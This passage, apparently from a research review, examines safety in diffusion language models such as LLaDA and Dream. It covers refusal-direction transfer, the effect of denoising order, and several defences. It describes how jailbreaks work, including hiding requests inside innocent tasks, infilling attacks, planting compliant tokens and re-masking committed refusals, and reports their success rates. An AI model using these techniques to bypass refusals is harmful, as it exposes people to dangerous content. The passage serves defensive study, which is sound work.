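Goel and colleagues then tested the models with some layers skipped. With four layers skipped, the chat version of LLaDA kept 94% of its original score on the GSM8K maths problems, while the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Dream kept 42% and 18%. The chat version of Dream also lost a larger share of its score than the chat version of Qwen2.5 on the other three benchmarks. Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more robust than Qwen2.5, but this compares the Dream base model, which kept 68% on GSM8K, with the chat version of Qwen2.5.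 On this measure, Dream shows little sign of having become like LLaDA.

This is consistent with the circuit results, because a layer profile averages over everything the model computes and could stay nearly the same while one task moves to different layers.

It is also limited evidence about whether steering vectors can be copied from Qwen2.5 to Dream, because Goel and colleagues compared each layer only with the next layer of the same model. Rotating a model's activations, as in the earlier toy example, would leave its layer profile unchanged but break its old steering vectors. The similar profiles suggest that Dream and Qwen2.5 divide the work between layers in a similar way, so the layer where a tool worked in Qwen2.5 is a sensible place to start in Dream, but they don't show that the directions still match.

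### What sparse autoencoders find in diffusion models

Sparse autoencoders offer a more detailed view by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. For an activation $h$, the autoencoder computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h+b_E)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_D z+b_D$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_D$ is one feature's direction, and training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible.

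*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) trained autoencoders with about 16,000 features at six layers of Dream and LLaDA, and did the same for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. In a diffusion model, the activation at a masked position holds the model's developing guess about a missing token, while the activation at an unmasked position represents text the model can already see. So for Dream and LLaDA, the paper masked training texts at random levels and trained separate autoencoders on masked and unmasked positions.

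Each autoencoder was tested by replacing the activations at one layer with its reconstructions and measuring the change in the model's loss. In an autoregressive model, this replacement normally increases the loss because the reconstructions omit some information. In the early layers of the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA, it sometimes reduced the loss when the autoencoder could use only a few features per activation.

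A plausible explanation is that the discarded part contains noise that worsens the model's predictions. This would fit with the effect generally shrinking as Wang and colleagues allowed more features and the reconstructions became more faithful. Redundancy in the early layers can't fully explain the effect, since Dream shows it without LLaDA's plateau. A reconstruction that lowers the average loss on general text can still lose information relevant to safety, because harmful requests make up little of such text.

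Wang and colleagues also steered the models by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream. In the diffusion models, they repeated this at each of 30 denoising steps. Their score is the gain in how strongly the text expresses the feature's concept, plus 0.3 times the relative improvement in fluency, measured by perplexity. The Dream figures below are for whichever dictionary, masked or unmasked, scored higher at that layer.

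| Layer | Score, Qwen2.5 | Score, Dream | Concept gain, Qwen2.5 | Concept gain, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

Dream has the higher score at five of the six layers. Up to layer 14, steering changes the concept about equally in both models, and Dream scores higher at the first three layers because steering damages its fluency less. At the two deepest layers only, steering also changes the concept more in Dream. The gap is largest at layer 27, partly because steering hardly works on Qwen2.5 there.

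These results show that the method transfers when refitted, but not that a feature from Qwen2.5 works in Dream, because each model had its own dictionary.

Wang and colleagues inserted a dictionary trained on Dream's base model into the chat version and compared it with one trained on the chat version. The two worked almost equally well at the five shallower layers, but at layer 27 the base model's dictionary increased the loss much more, particularly on the chat model's own responses. Instruction tuning therefore seems to leave most of Dream's features usable but to change the deepest layer substantially. Dream also learns to refuse during instruction tuning, so a base dictionary may be least reliable at the layer where some of that training shows up.

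The features that Wang and colleagues describe come from ordinary text, such as the letters "ht", single-letter variables in mathematical notation and mentions of the Internet of Things. None of their examples involves refusal or harmful content. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) also trained sparse autoencoders on LLaDA, Dream and two smaller diffusion models, but studied only sentiment, topic and style. They found that these features emerged in the last quarter of denoising in Dream, and they link this timing to Dream's autoregressive starting point. A vector from Qwen2.5 might therefore point in the right direction in Dream but have little effect if applied at the wrong denoising step.

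### Copying weights and neurons

The clearest evidence of copying across the boundary concerns weights. Qin and colleagues subtracted the weights of an autoregressive base model from those of its fine-tuned version, and added the difference to the converted diffusion model:

$$D_{\text{new}}=D_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(A_{\text{tuned}}-A_{\text{base}})$$

$A$ stands for the autoregressive weights, $D$ for the diffusion weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update.

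Adding the instruction-tuning update of Qwen2.5 to the Dream base model raised its score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, from 20.8% to 40.2%, compared with 38.4% for Dream's own chat version. On a test of instruction following, the score rose from 49.7% to 59.2%, still below the chat version's 63.0%. But in DiffuCoder, another converted model, a similar update slightly lowered two of three coding scores.

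Copying an update from Dream to Qwen2.5 mostly fails. When Qin and colleagues added Dream's instruction-tuning update to the Qwen2.5 base model, its GSM8K score fell from 62.5% to 56.0%. They suggest that an update depends on features of the model it was learned in. Dream inherited many of the features that the Qwen2.5 update relies on, but Qwen2.5 lacks any that Dream acquired during conversion. If the same holds for activation vectors, a refusal direction from Qwen2.5 would be more likely to work in Dream than one from Dream would be to work in Qwen2.5.

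In a more controlled experiment, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen2.5 and Dream base models on the same 100,000 maths examples. The two weight updates were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.009. But when they applied each update to Dream, its final-layer activations changed in much more similar ways. Comparing only the weights would therefore have missed most of what the two updates have in common. Safety training may likewise have produced similar internal changes in Qwen2.5 and Dream through very different weight updates.

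None of these tests measured refusal, although the instruction-tuning update presumably includes any safety training the chat version of Qwen2.5 received at that stage. Qin and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues that transferred updates from preference alignment, which trains a model to favour the answers people prefer. Preference alignment is closer to safety training, but its data can concern helpfulness or style as much as harm.

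*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues, 2026) found that safety-related neurons identified in Qwen2.5 also control refusal in diffusion models converted from it.

The label "safety neuron" can cover different functions. In Qwen3-4B, an autoregressive model, *Perturbation Probing* (2026) identified 50 neurons that determine which standard refusal the model uses, but not whether it refuses. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) similarly warns that disabling such neurons in vision-language models may remove the decision to refuse or only its usual wording.

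### How refusal can survive when circuits change

The overlap of 0.008 is for Countdown, and refusal probably resembles the names task more, so the low figure need not conflict with the survival of safety neurons. A model can usually detect a harmful request from the prompt alone, which is fully visible before generation begins. Kong and colleagues propose that conversion preserves inherited computation where it still suits the task, and a check that depends only on the prompt should be easy to keep. Writing the refusal is different because a diffusion model can use later words to fill in earlier gaps. Conversion might therefore preserve the recognition of harm better than the process that writes the refusal.

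The two findings also concern different parts of the network. Kong and colleagues counted connections between whole attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, each of which contains thousands of neurons. A neuron could keep responding to harmful requests even if it now receives the relevant information by another route. Their infilling results show how this can happen, since Qwen2.5 and Dream had an overlap of 0.225 for connections but 0.429 for the 100 most important components. On the names task, however, the component overlap was only 0.105, so components don't always survive better than connections.

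Kong and colleagues studied base models, but refusal depends heavily on chat training, which Qwen2.5 and Dream received separately. Perhaps the Qwen2.5 base model already had neurons that respond to harmful content, conversion left them largely intact, and each model's chat training then connected them to refusal. Dream could then share these neurons with Qwen2.5 without having inherited any refusal training. Comparing the same neurons in the two base models and the two chat models would test this explanation.

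### Translating a vector between models

When two models don't share coordinates, a learned map may still be able to translate between them. Researchers run both models on the same texts, record pairs of activations $h_n^A$ and $h_n^B$, and look for a matrix $W$ that turns one into the other:

$$W=\arg\min_{M}\sum_n\lVert M h_n^A-h_n^B\rVert^2$$

The map $W$ takes a vector $v$ from model A to $Wv$ in model B. For the toy model rotated by 90 degrees, fitting $W$ on ordinary text would recover the rotation and give the correct refusal direction, even with no refusals in that text.

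*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a linear transformation of this kind to connect steering vectors for the same concepts in different language models. Bosco and Srinivasan mapped refusal directions between autoregressive architectures, with mixed success. For probes, the mapping can run in the opposite direction. In the forum post *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, the author trained a probe on one small model, then mapped a second model's activations into the first model's space and ran the probe there.

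These results make it plausible that a mapped refusal vector would work in a diffusion model, but fitting the map raises new problems. Qwen2.5's causal mask keeps information about later tokens out of early prompt positions, and no map can recover it, so it is safest to match the two models at positions near the end of the prompt. For response positions, researchers would also have to choose a masking level and, if the diffusion model lacks the one-position shift, correct for the difference.

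The texts used to fit the map also matter. If they are mainly harmful and harmless requests, the map can learn the distinction between them directly from model B, which is close to fitting a new refusal direction. Fitting the map on general text is a stricter test of whether the original vector transfers.

The simplest way to map a vector from Qwen2.5 to Dream is to leave it unchanged. If the unchanged vector works, the old coordinates have survived conversion well enough to use. If it fails but a map fitted on general text works, the coordinates have changed in a way the map can correct. If both fail but a direction newly fitted on Dream works, then probably either the two models represent the distinction differently or the map was not accurate enough to transfer it.

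### Conversion that preserves representations

Peng and colleagues tried to stop the coordinates from moving in the first place. They converted small Qwen3 models while a frozen copy of the original served as a reference. The frozen copy reads each training text in full, from left to right, while the new model reads a partly masked version with attention in both directions. In addition to the usual diffusion loss, the new model incurs a penalty at each layer and position:

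$$1-\cos\!\big(h_{\text{diffusion}},\,h_{\text{autoregressive}}\big)$$

The penalty is zero when the two activations point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.

After the same number of training steps, the penalty improved results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The share of problems with at least one correct solution in ten attempts rose from 24.9% to 31.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 31.1% to 40.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Doubling the penalty's default weight made the smaller model's results worse, so some freedom to depart from the original seems useful.

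In another experiment, Peng and colleagues froze the token embeddings and the feed-forward layers during conversion. Training became up to twice as fast, and the HumanEval score rose slightly. This matters for reusing neurons because every feed-forward neuron keeps exactly the weights it had in the autoregressive model. Its activity can still change, because the attention layers that feed into it change during training.

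Models converted in this way should be the best candidates for copying a safety vector without a map. But the penalty alone doesn't guarantee success, because a small part of an activation can matter a lot for safety. Suppose the original model's activation on a harmful request, scaled to length 1, is about $(0.95,0.31)$, and the second coordinate signals harm. An activation of $(1,0)$ in the converted model would have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it, even though the harm signal is gone. Peng and colleagues evaluated only programming, so whether refusal survives their method is an open question.

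Neither they nor Qin, Kong or Wang and their colleagues copied a refusal vector from an autoregressive model into its diffusion descendant. A first test that needs little compute would be to fit a refusal direction separately in the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Dream and measure the cosine similarity between the two. Unrelated directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular, so even a similarity of 0.3 would be strong evidence of shared structure. That wouldn't be enough for a practical monitor, because one built on the Qwen2.5 direction would still have to separate harmful from harmless requests in Dream about as well as one fitted to Dream itself.

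## How denoising order affects refusal

A masked diffusion model's activations determine what it predicts at each position, but the sampler selects which predictions become text. If that selection affects refusal, an intervention on activations could work under one sampler and fail under another, even with the same weights.

Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, compared how refusal develops step by step under autoregressive and diffusion sampling. They conclude that the sampling strategy plays a central role in safety, separately from the representations a model has learned.

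Rahimi and colleagues' main tool is a signal called SRI (Step-Wise Refusal Internal Dynamics). It measures how closely the model's internal representations align with refusal at each generation step, which shows whether refusal forms, holds, fades or comes back. In some harmful generations, they found what they call incomplete internal recovery, where the internal state moves back towards refusal without fully reaching it. This movement is not visible in the generated text. It suggests that the model had not simply failed to detect the harm in the request.

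They also built SRI Guard, a detector that uses this signal during generation. It generalises to unseen attacks and performs about as well as the best existing defences, with less than a hundredth of their overhead. The framework handles both autoregressive and diffusion models, so the method appears to transfer when refitted. A detector fitted to one sampler might still need refitting for another, because a different order or number of steps changes the sequence of activations it reads.

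Detectors for diffusion models can also use activations at response positions that are still empty, which autoregressive models lack. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues trained linear classifiers on these activations in LLaDA to catch jailbreaks before the sampler commits any tokens.

### The same weights in different orders

Changing the denoising order while keeping the weights fixed is the most direct way to separate the sampler's effect from that of the representations. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on LLaDA and Dream under five denoising orders. Besides PAIR, it uses ReNeLLM, which rewords the request and places it inside an innocent-looking task, and DIJA, an infilling attack. The table gives attack success rates without any added defence.

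| Model | Attack | Left to right | Right to left | Most confident first | Lowest entropy first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | PAIR | 71.3% | 76.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| LLaDA | ReNeLLM | 51.9% | 54.4% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 58.1% |
| LLaDA | DIJA | 81.3% | 79.4% | 83.1% | 84.4% | 76.9% |
| Dream | PAIR | 19.4% | 0.6% | 11.3% | 18.8% | 11.3% |
| Dream | ReNeLLM | 49.4% | 0.0% | 40.6% | 50.0% | 11.9% |
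| Dream | DIJA | 87.5% | 85.0% | 84.4% | 80.6% | 83.1% |

Denoising order hardly matters for LLaDA, as no attack's result varies by more than 8 points. Dream's results vary much more, but the differences don't always reflect safety. When Dream generates text from right to left, it mostly produces end-of-text tokens, which Jeung and colleagues attribute to its initialization from Qwen2.5. The low ReNeLLM figure under random order could have a similar cause.

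In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) also found a small effect in LLaDA. When they committed tokens in random order instead of by confidence, attack success on a set of jailbreak prompts fell from 24.0% to 20.7%. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell much further, from 74.7% to 63.9%. They argue that random order is safer because the confidence rule discards refusal words that score slightly below compliant ones. On jailbreak prompts, "sorry" and "Here" were both highly probable in LLaDA's deep layers, at different positions in the same response.

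So order alone seems to have only a modest effect on refusal in LLaDA. Rahimi and colleagues' broader claim could still hold, because autoregressive and diffusion sampling also differ in other ways, such as how many tokens they commit at once.

### What early tokens do to the rest

The sampler matters more once particular tokens are committed. Li and colleagues call the lasting influence of these tokens "denoising-path dependence." Forcing LLaDA to open with agreeable words raised attack success on plainly harmful requests by 76.9 points, while forcing it to open with "Sorry" lowered attack success on jailbreak prompts by 24.3 points.

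They then inserted "Sorry" at different steps of a 64-step denoising run, always at the first position. Earlier insertions reduced attack success more, and an early one reduced it by about 22.6 points more than one midway through.

The same dependence exists outside safety. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) studies how it reduces accuracy: when a model commits to an answer before reasoning and never remasks it, the model conditions its reasoning on that answer. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) treats this as an alignment problem and examines whether later evidence can still change a decision the model has committed to.

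In LLaDA, early denoising steps largely coincide with early token positions. To separate their effects, *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) plants a fixed phrase at different positions in a 128-token response before denoising begins. The base models, which have had no chat training, receive a refusal, and the chat models a compliant phrase. The table shows attack success rates on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests.

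| Model | Planted phrase | None | At 1% | At 12.5% | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base | Refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 16.6% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream base | Refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA chat | Compliance | 1.3% | 93.9% | 71.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream chat | Compliance | 1.9% | 74.1% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

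Position matters even when every phrase is committed equally early. Wang and colleagues also conclude that early commitments have a substantial effect at any position. This holds for LLaDA, where a phrase three-quarters of the way through still raises attack success to 29.7%, but in the chat version of Dream, a phrase in the second half adds only about 3 percentage points. Dream may have kept some of Qwen2.5's tendency to rely mainly on the text to the left.

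Jeung and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly. They took 150 harmful prompts with harmful answers, revealed each answer one token at a time, and compared the chat and base versions of LLaDA at every step:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_S)\,\big\Vert\,P_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_S)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_S$ is the part of the answer revealed so far, and both distributions are for the next token to be revealed. The KL divergence is zero when the two versions make identical predictions, so it measures how much the chat training still affects the predictions. It was high in the first few steps and then dropped quickly.

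Revealing the tokens in random order produced the same drop. Random order spreads the early tokens across the answer, so their position can't explain the result. But each step also adds a harmful token to the context, so early steps may matter mainly because little harmful text exists yet. This could also help explain why removing the refusal direction early in denoising had the strongest effect on LLaDA.

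### Refusals that never reach the text

An unsafe answer might mean that refusal words never ranked high in the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues checked this by tracking those words at the first 16 positions. They counted a refusal signal whenever a refusal word was the top prediction at any of these positions, whether or not the sampler committed it. They measured persistence as the longest run of denoising steps in which the probability of refusal words stayed above a small threshold.

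| Model | Final answer | Refusal word predicted | Refusal word committed | Mean persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA | Safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream | Unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream | Safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

In nearly all the unsafe runs, then, a refusal word was the top prediction at some point, but the sampler rarely committed one.

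The 98% and 96% figures probably overstate how often the models were close to refusing. The list of refusal words for Dream includes "really", "information" and "Important", which are common in ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues filtered their lists against harmless prompts, but those prompts were programming problems, where such words are rare. The threshold for persistence is also low, at about 0.6% of the probability for LLaDA and 0.2% for Dream. The difference in persistence between safe and unsafe runs is more convincing, because the same definitions apply to both.

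### Defences that change the sampler

Wang and colleagues turned this finding into a defence called Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC), which needs no training. It watches the leading positions during the early steps and adds up the probability of refusal words, $m_{\text{ref}}$, and of compliant words such as "Sure", $m_{\text{cmp}}$. It commits the most probable refusal word at a position if two inequalities hold for three steps in a row:

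$$m_{\text{ref}}\ge\tau,\qquad m_{\text{ref}}\ge m_{\text{cmp}}+\delta$$

The threshold $\tau$ rules out negligible signals, and the margin $\delta$ ensures that refusal is more probable than compliance. A refusal word must also be among the model's top candidates. Suppose "sorry" has a probability of 0.30 at the second position and "Sure" has 0.10. The ordinary sampler may leave that position masked because other positions have higher confidence, and "sorry" may no longer be more probable than "Sure" by the time the position is filled. RAEC would commit "sorry" after three steps.

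On the HarmBench requests, RAEC reduced attack success from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream. With DIJA added, attack success fell from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% for Dream. Accuracy on maths problems and news classification changed by at most half a percentage point. Neither task tests whether RAEC makes a model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, which is the obvious risk of committing refusals early.

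The version of DIJA in these tests was also unusually weak. On JailbreakBench, it succeeded against undefended LLaDA in only 8% of cases, compared with 87.5% in the tests by Jeung and colleagues. Different judges and set-ups may explain much of the gap, but RAEC's results are weak evidence of how RAEC would perform against the stronger version.

DiffuGuard, the defence that Li and colleagues built, has two parts. The first mixes randomness into the choice of tokens to commit and reduces it over the $N$ denoising steps:

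$$\text{score}_i=(1-\alpha_n)\,c_i+\alpha_n R_i,\qquad \alpha_n=\alpha_0\Big(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\Big)$$

At step $n$, $c_i$ is the model's confidence in its prediction at position $i$, $R_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha_0$ sets the initial amount of randomness. The added randomness gives refusal words a better chance early on, and selection returns to the ordinary rule by the end. This method avoids most of the damage caused by fully random selection, and LLaDA scores 71.7% on GSM8K with it.

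The second part, a representation-level check, compares the average hidden state for the harmful request alone with the average for the full prompt, including any text an attacker has added around the request. If the cosine distance between the two averages is too large, DiffuGuard remasks part of the first generation block and regenerates that part, forbidding the tokens that were there before.

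DiffuGuard cut the average attack success rate across four diffusion models and six attack tests from 47.9% to 27.8%. The better-known figure of 14.7% comes from combining DiffuGuard with Self-reminder, a safety instruction in the system prompt that alone lowers the average to about 33%.

Against DIJA, nearly all the benefit came from the hidden-state check. Attack success on LLaDA fell from 98.7% to 51.9% with the full method, but only to 98.1% with the random part alone. The check needs the harmful request separately from the text around it, so someone defending a real system would first have to work out which part of the prompt is the request.

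### Priming and recovery

In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) found that a few agreeable or harmful tokens appearing partway through denoising can make the rest of the response harmful, even in a model that normally refuses. They call this the priming vulnerability.

This happens because, as noted earlier, models get little training in turning a partly harmful answer into a refusal. Let $r_0$ be a fully masked response and $r_t$ one that already contains harmful tokens. Ordinary safety training lowers $P(y\mid x,r_0)$, the probability of a harmful answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ when starting from $r_0$, but this does not guarantee that $P(y\mid x,r_t)$ is low.

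Their remedy, Recovery Alignment, trains the model on these contaminated states. The procedure takes a harmful answer from an existing dataset, masks most of it, and has the model fill in the masked part. A reward model scores the finished response for safety and usefulness, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring completions more likely. Only a few harmful tokens stay visible early in training, and the number rises steadily because starting with the hardest cases can make training unstable.

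Yamabe and Sakuma tested the method by planting tokens from harmful answers in LLaDA's responses to the JailbreakBench requests. The "ordinary reward training" row gives results for training that uses the same reward but always starts from a fully masked response.

| LLaDA version | None planted | About 1 token | About 4 | About 8 | About 16 | About 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | 17.3% | 44.0% | 68.7% | 88.7% | 96.7% |
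| Ordinary reward training | 1.7% | 7.3% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 76.7% | 92.3% |
| Recovery Alignment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 50.7% |

A single harmful token in a 128-token response raises the original model's attack success rate from 2.0% to 17.3%. Ordinary reward training reduces this vulnerability a little, while Recovery Alignment nearly eliminates it for up to eight harmful tokens. With about 32, or a quarter of the response, attacks still succeed half the time against the model trained with Recovery Alignment.

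The benefit extends to attacks that don't directly alter the response. PAIR's success rate fell from 44.3% to 10.0%, and Crescendo, which escalates over a conversation, fell from 81.3% to 45.0%. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that any harmful answer has to pass through partly harmful states, which gives a model trained on those states another chance to detect the harm. However, ReNeLLM still succeeded 72.3% of the time and DIJA 35.7%.

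LLaDA's average over eleven capability benchmarks barely changed, from 52.2% to 52.6%, but some individual scores changed more. Its TruthfulQA score rose by almost 6 points, while its score on HumanEval, the programming test, fell from 22.0% to 17.1%.

### Refusing in the middle of a response

Safety work on autoregressive models often assumes that attackers and defenders compete to control the first few tokens of a response. *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) argues that defenders of a diffusion model should protect the middle tokens instead.

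They offer two reasons. First, phrases they planted later in LLaDA's responses produced more harmful answers. Second, attackers seem to have trouble reaching the middle of a response through the prompt alone. An optimisation attack succeeded 33% of the time when aimed at the first token, but only 2% when aimed at the thirtieth. They attribute this to LLaDA's tendency to write from left to right, which was almost identical for harmless and harmful prompts.

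The first reason conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that planted phrases had the most effect at the start. Differences in wording probably explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase at every position, but Xie and colleagues used agreeable openings at the start and, in the middle, phrases that continue a set of instructions. A model can follow an agreeable opening with a refusal, whereas a phrase that assumes earlier instructions may push it to supply them. Xie and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't show that middle positions matter more in general.

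The resulting method, MOSA (Middle-tOken Safety Alignment), trains LLaDA to place a refusal somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens. For a sentence $s$ of $n$ tokens, it finds the position in this window where the model considers the sentence most likely:

$$M(s)=\max_k\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(s_j\text{ at position }k+j-1)$$

The reward is $M(s_{\text{safe}})-M(s_{\text{harmful}})$, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Every safe sentence ends with an end-of-text token, so even if an attacker controls the opening, the answer should stop soon after that. Training used 3,000 harmful questions and took about 12 minutes on two data-centre GPUs.

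Xie and colleagues report that MOSA preserves performance in coding, maths and general reasoning. Yamabe and Sakuma, who used it as a baseline, found a moderate safety benefit. It lowered PAIR's success rate against LLaDA from 44.3% to 27.3%, but DIJA's only from 92.0% to 86.7%. Attacks that planted about 16 harmful tokens still succeeded 79.7% of the time.

These weaknesses are unsurprising because Xie and colleagues designed MOSA for attackers who can only send prompts. MOSA changes where in the response the model learns to refuse, but its training always starts from a fully masked response.

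### Stopping at any position

A2D (Any-Order, Any-Step Defense) drops the assumption that a refusal belongs at any particular place. Jeung and colleagues mask random parts of a harmful answer and train the model to predict an end-of-text token at every masked position. For harmless answers, and for refusals of harmful requests, the targets remain the original tokens:

$$\text{target}_i=\begin{cases}\text{end-of-text}&\text{if the answer is harmful}\\ y_i&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

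The rest of A2D's training follows the standard masked diffusion procedure. Because the masking level varies, the model learns to stop at both early and late stages of denoising. A2D therefore trains on answers that are already partly harmful, as Recovery Alignment does.

A2D was applied to chat models that already had safety training, and the resulting models were tested on HarmBench. The last three columns give average scores on capability benchmarks.

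| Model | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Planted opening | DIJA | General knowledge | Maths and science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 77.5% | 56.5% | 69.6% | 82.9% | 66.6 | 41.4 | 32.6 |
| LLaDA with A2D | 12.3% | 16.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 66.2 | 40.6 | 35.0 |
| Dream | 11.0% | 41.5% | 64.0% | 84.4% | 63.0 | 57.2 | 57.4 |
| Dream with A2D | 3.8% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 62.2 | 55.9 | 57.4 |

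The protection also held under all five denoising orders, and DIJA succeeded against LLaDA at most 1.3% of the time. In a harder test, the model had to supply one missing sentence in an otherwise complete harmful answer, and attack success was again close to zero.

A2D defends against infilling better than Recovery Alignment. On JailbreakBench, the infilling attack DIJA succeeded 35.7% of the time after Recovery Alignment and 1.3% of the time after A2D, from similar starting points, although the two studies used different set-ups. A2D's task is also easier, because the model only has to stop writing, whereas with Recovery Alignment it has to build a safe response around whatever harmful text is already there.

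Models with A2D answered every prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Of 70 long harmless prompts, LLaDA answered about six fewer with A2D than without it (47.1% versus 55.7%), while LLaDA-1.5 answered six more.

The probability of an end-of-text token rises as harmful text appears, so it also works as a built-in monitor. Jeung and colleagues used its value at the leftmost masked position in the first step to decide whether to stop immediately. At a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA-1.5 refused harmful requests six times faster and wrongly rejected 1.6% of the XSTest prompts. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times faster but also caused more false alarms.

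Safety training of this kind still relies on the sampler to keep committed tokens in place. In *Re-Mask and Redirect*, Singh found that when an attacker can undo these commitments, attacks succeed 74 to 82% of the time on HarmBench across all three publicly available safety-tuned diffusion models. Developers who run a model on their own servers can prevent this, but those who release its weights cannot.

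### Does diffusion sampling make models safer?

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* that iterative denoising, which has mostly looked like a weakness so far, also protects diffusion models against attacks designed for autoregressive ones. The GCG attack, which optimises a string of characters, succeeded against LLaDA-1.5 on only 16% of the JailbreakBench requests. They compare this with about 50% for Llama-3-8B in an earlier study.

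They propose that each denoising step tends to move a response back towards safety. Let $D_t$ be the probability that the response is unsafe with $t$ steps left. If every step multiplies this probability by at most $\alpha_t<1$, an attack that raises it to $\delta$ with $t^*$ steps left ends with

$$D_0\le\delta\prod_{t=1}^{t^*}\alpha_t$$

If $\delta=0.8$ and every $\alpha_t$ is 0.9, for example, the probability falls below 0.1 after 20 steps.

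The shrinking factor is an assumption with some empirical support. He et al. sampled answers at each step of the GCG runs and checked them for stock safety phrases. The estimated share of unsafe answers declined as denoising went on. *GPO-V* (2026), a study of diffusion models that also process images, describes a matching pattern called progressive refusal, in which a response begins with agreeable words and then turns into a refusal. Like He et al., it links this pattern to resistance against GCG.

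But the assumption can't hold for every attack, because later denoising steps can't remove tokens the sampler has already committed, even if they add a refusal. When Yamabe and Sakuma planted about 16 harmful tokens in LLaDA's response, 88.7% of the answers were harmful, even though more than 100 steps remained.

The GCG comparison also leaves the cause of LLaDA-1.5's resistance uncertain. To make the test fair, He and colleagues had the model generate text strictly from left to right, so a flexible order can't explain the resistance. Its training data or bidirectional attention might be responsible, or GCG may optimise the wrong objective for a diffusion model.

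Hiding a harmful request inside a larger, innocent-looking task defeats the advantage. Under ReNeLLM, an attack that does this, the estimated share of unsafe answers stayed high throughout denoising. The attack succeeded against LLaDA on 63% of requests, compared with 9% when He and colleagues kept its rewording but removed the surrounding task. They also used the same weakness to jailbreak Gemini Diffusion, Google's proprietary model.

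Adapting GCG to diffusion also removes most of the apparent advantage. Yamabe and Sakuma's version succeeded against LLaDA-1.5 on 49.5% of JailbreakBench requests, almost the same as the figure for Llama-3-8B. The two figures aren't exactly comparable because the responses were judged differently, but much of the original gap probably came from using an attack built for autoregressive models.

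## Detecting and steering away from harmful text during denoising

The refusal-direction experiments used steering to stop LLaDA from refusing. Using steering as a defence is harder because it has to push the model towards refusal without spoiling its answers to harmless requests. In May 2026, Lee and colleagues tested such a defence, Adaptive Steering and Remasking, which combines steering with a detector. It nearly eliminates one prompt-based attack on LLaDA and helps moderately against infilling, but gives Dream very little protection.

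### How the harm signal develops

Lee and colleagues first measured when signs of harm appear in LLaDA's activations. They gave the model harmful requests from JailbreakBench and computed the cosine similarity between a harmful direction and each token's activation in the first generation block. The similarity was low early in the block, rose in the middle and was highest towards the end, so a fixed steering strength would be too weak at some steps or needlessly strong at others.

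They then tracked risky tokens, which were those whose similarity was above a threshold when the sampler committed them. The threshold was set on harmless text. In successful attacks, 80% of these tokens were still above the threshold after 32 steps and 72% after 96 steps, compared with 64% and 60% in failed attacks.

Some persistence is unavoidable because LLaDA never changes a committed token, so only the surrounding text can lower its score. Persistence also differs only modestly between successful and failed attacks. Most risky tokens stay risky even when the attack fails, so their persistence can't determine the outcome.

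The figures may not apply to models that revise their text. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) describes a built-in stage in LLaDA2.1 that replaces committed tokens, and proposes returning doubtful tokens to the masked state instead. One of its rules remasks a token when the model's probability for it drops too low. This rule might not remove harmful text, since a harmful token can be very probable when its neighbours are harmful too.

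### How the steering adapts

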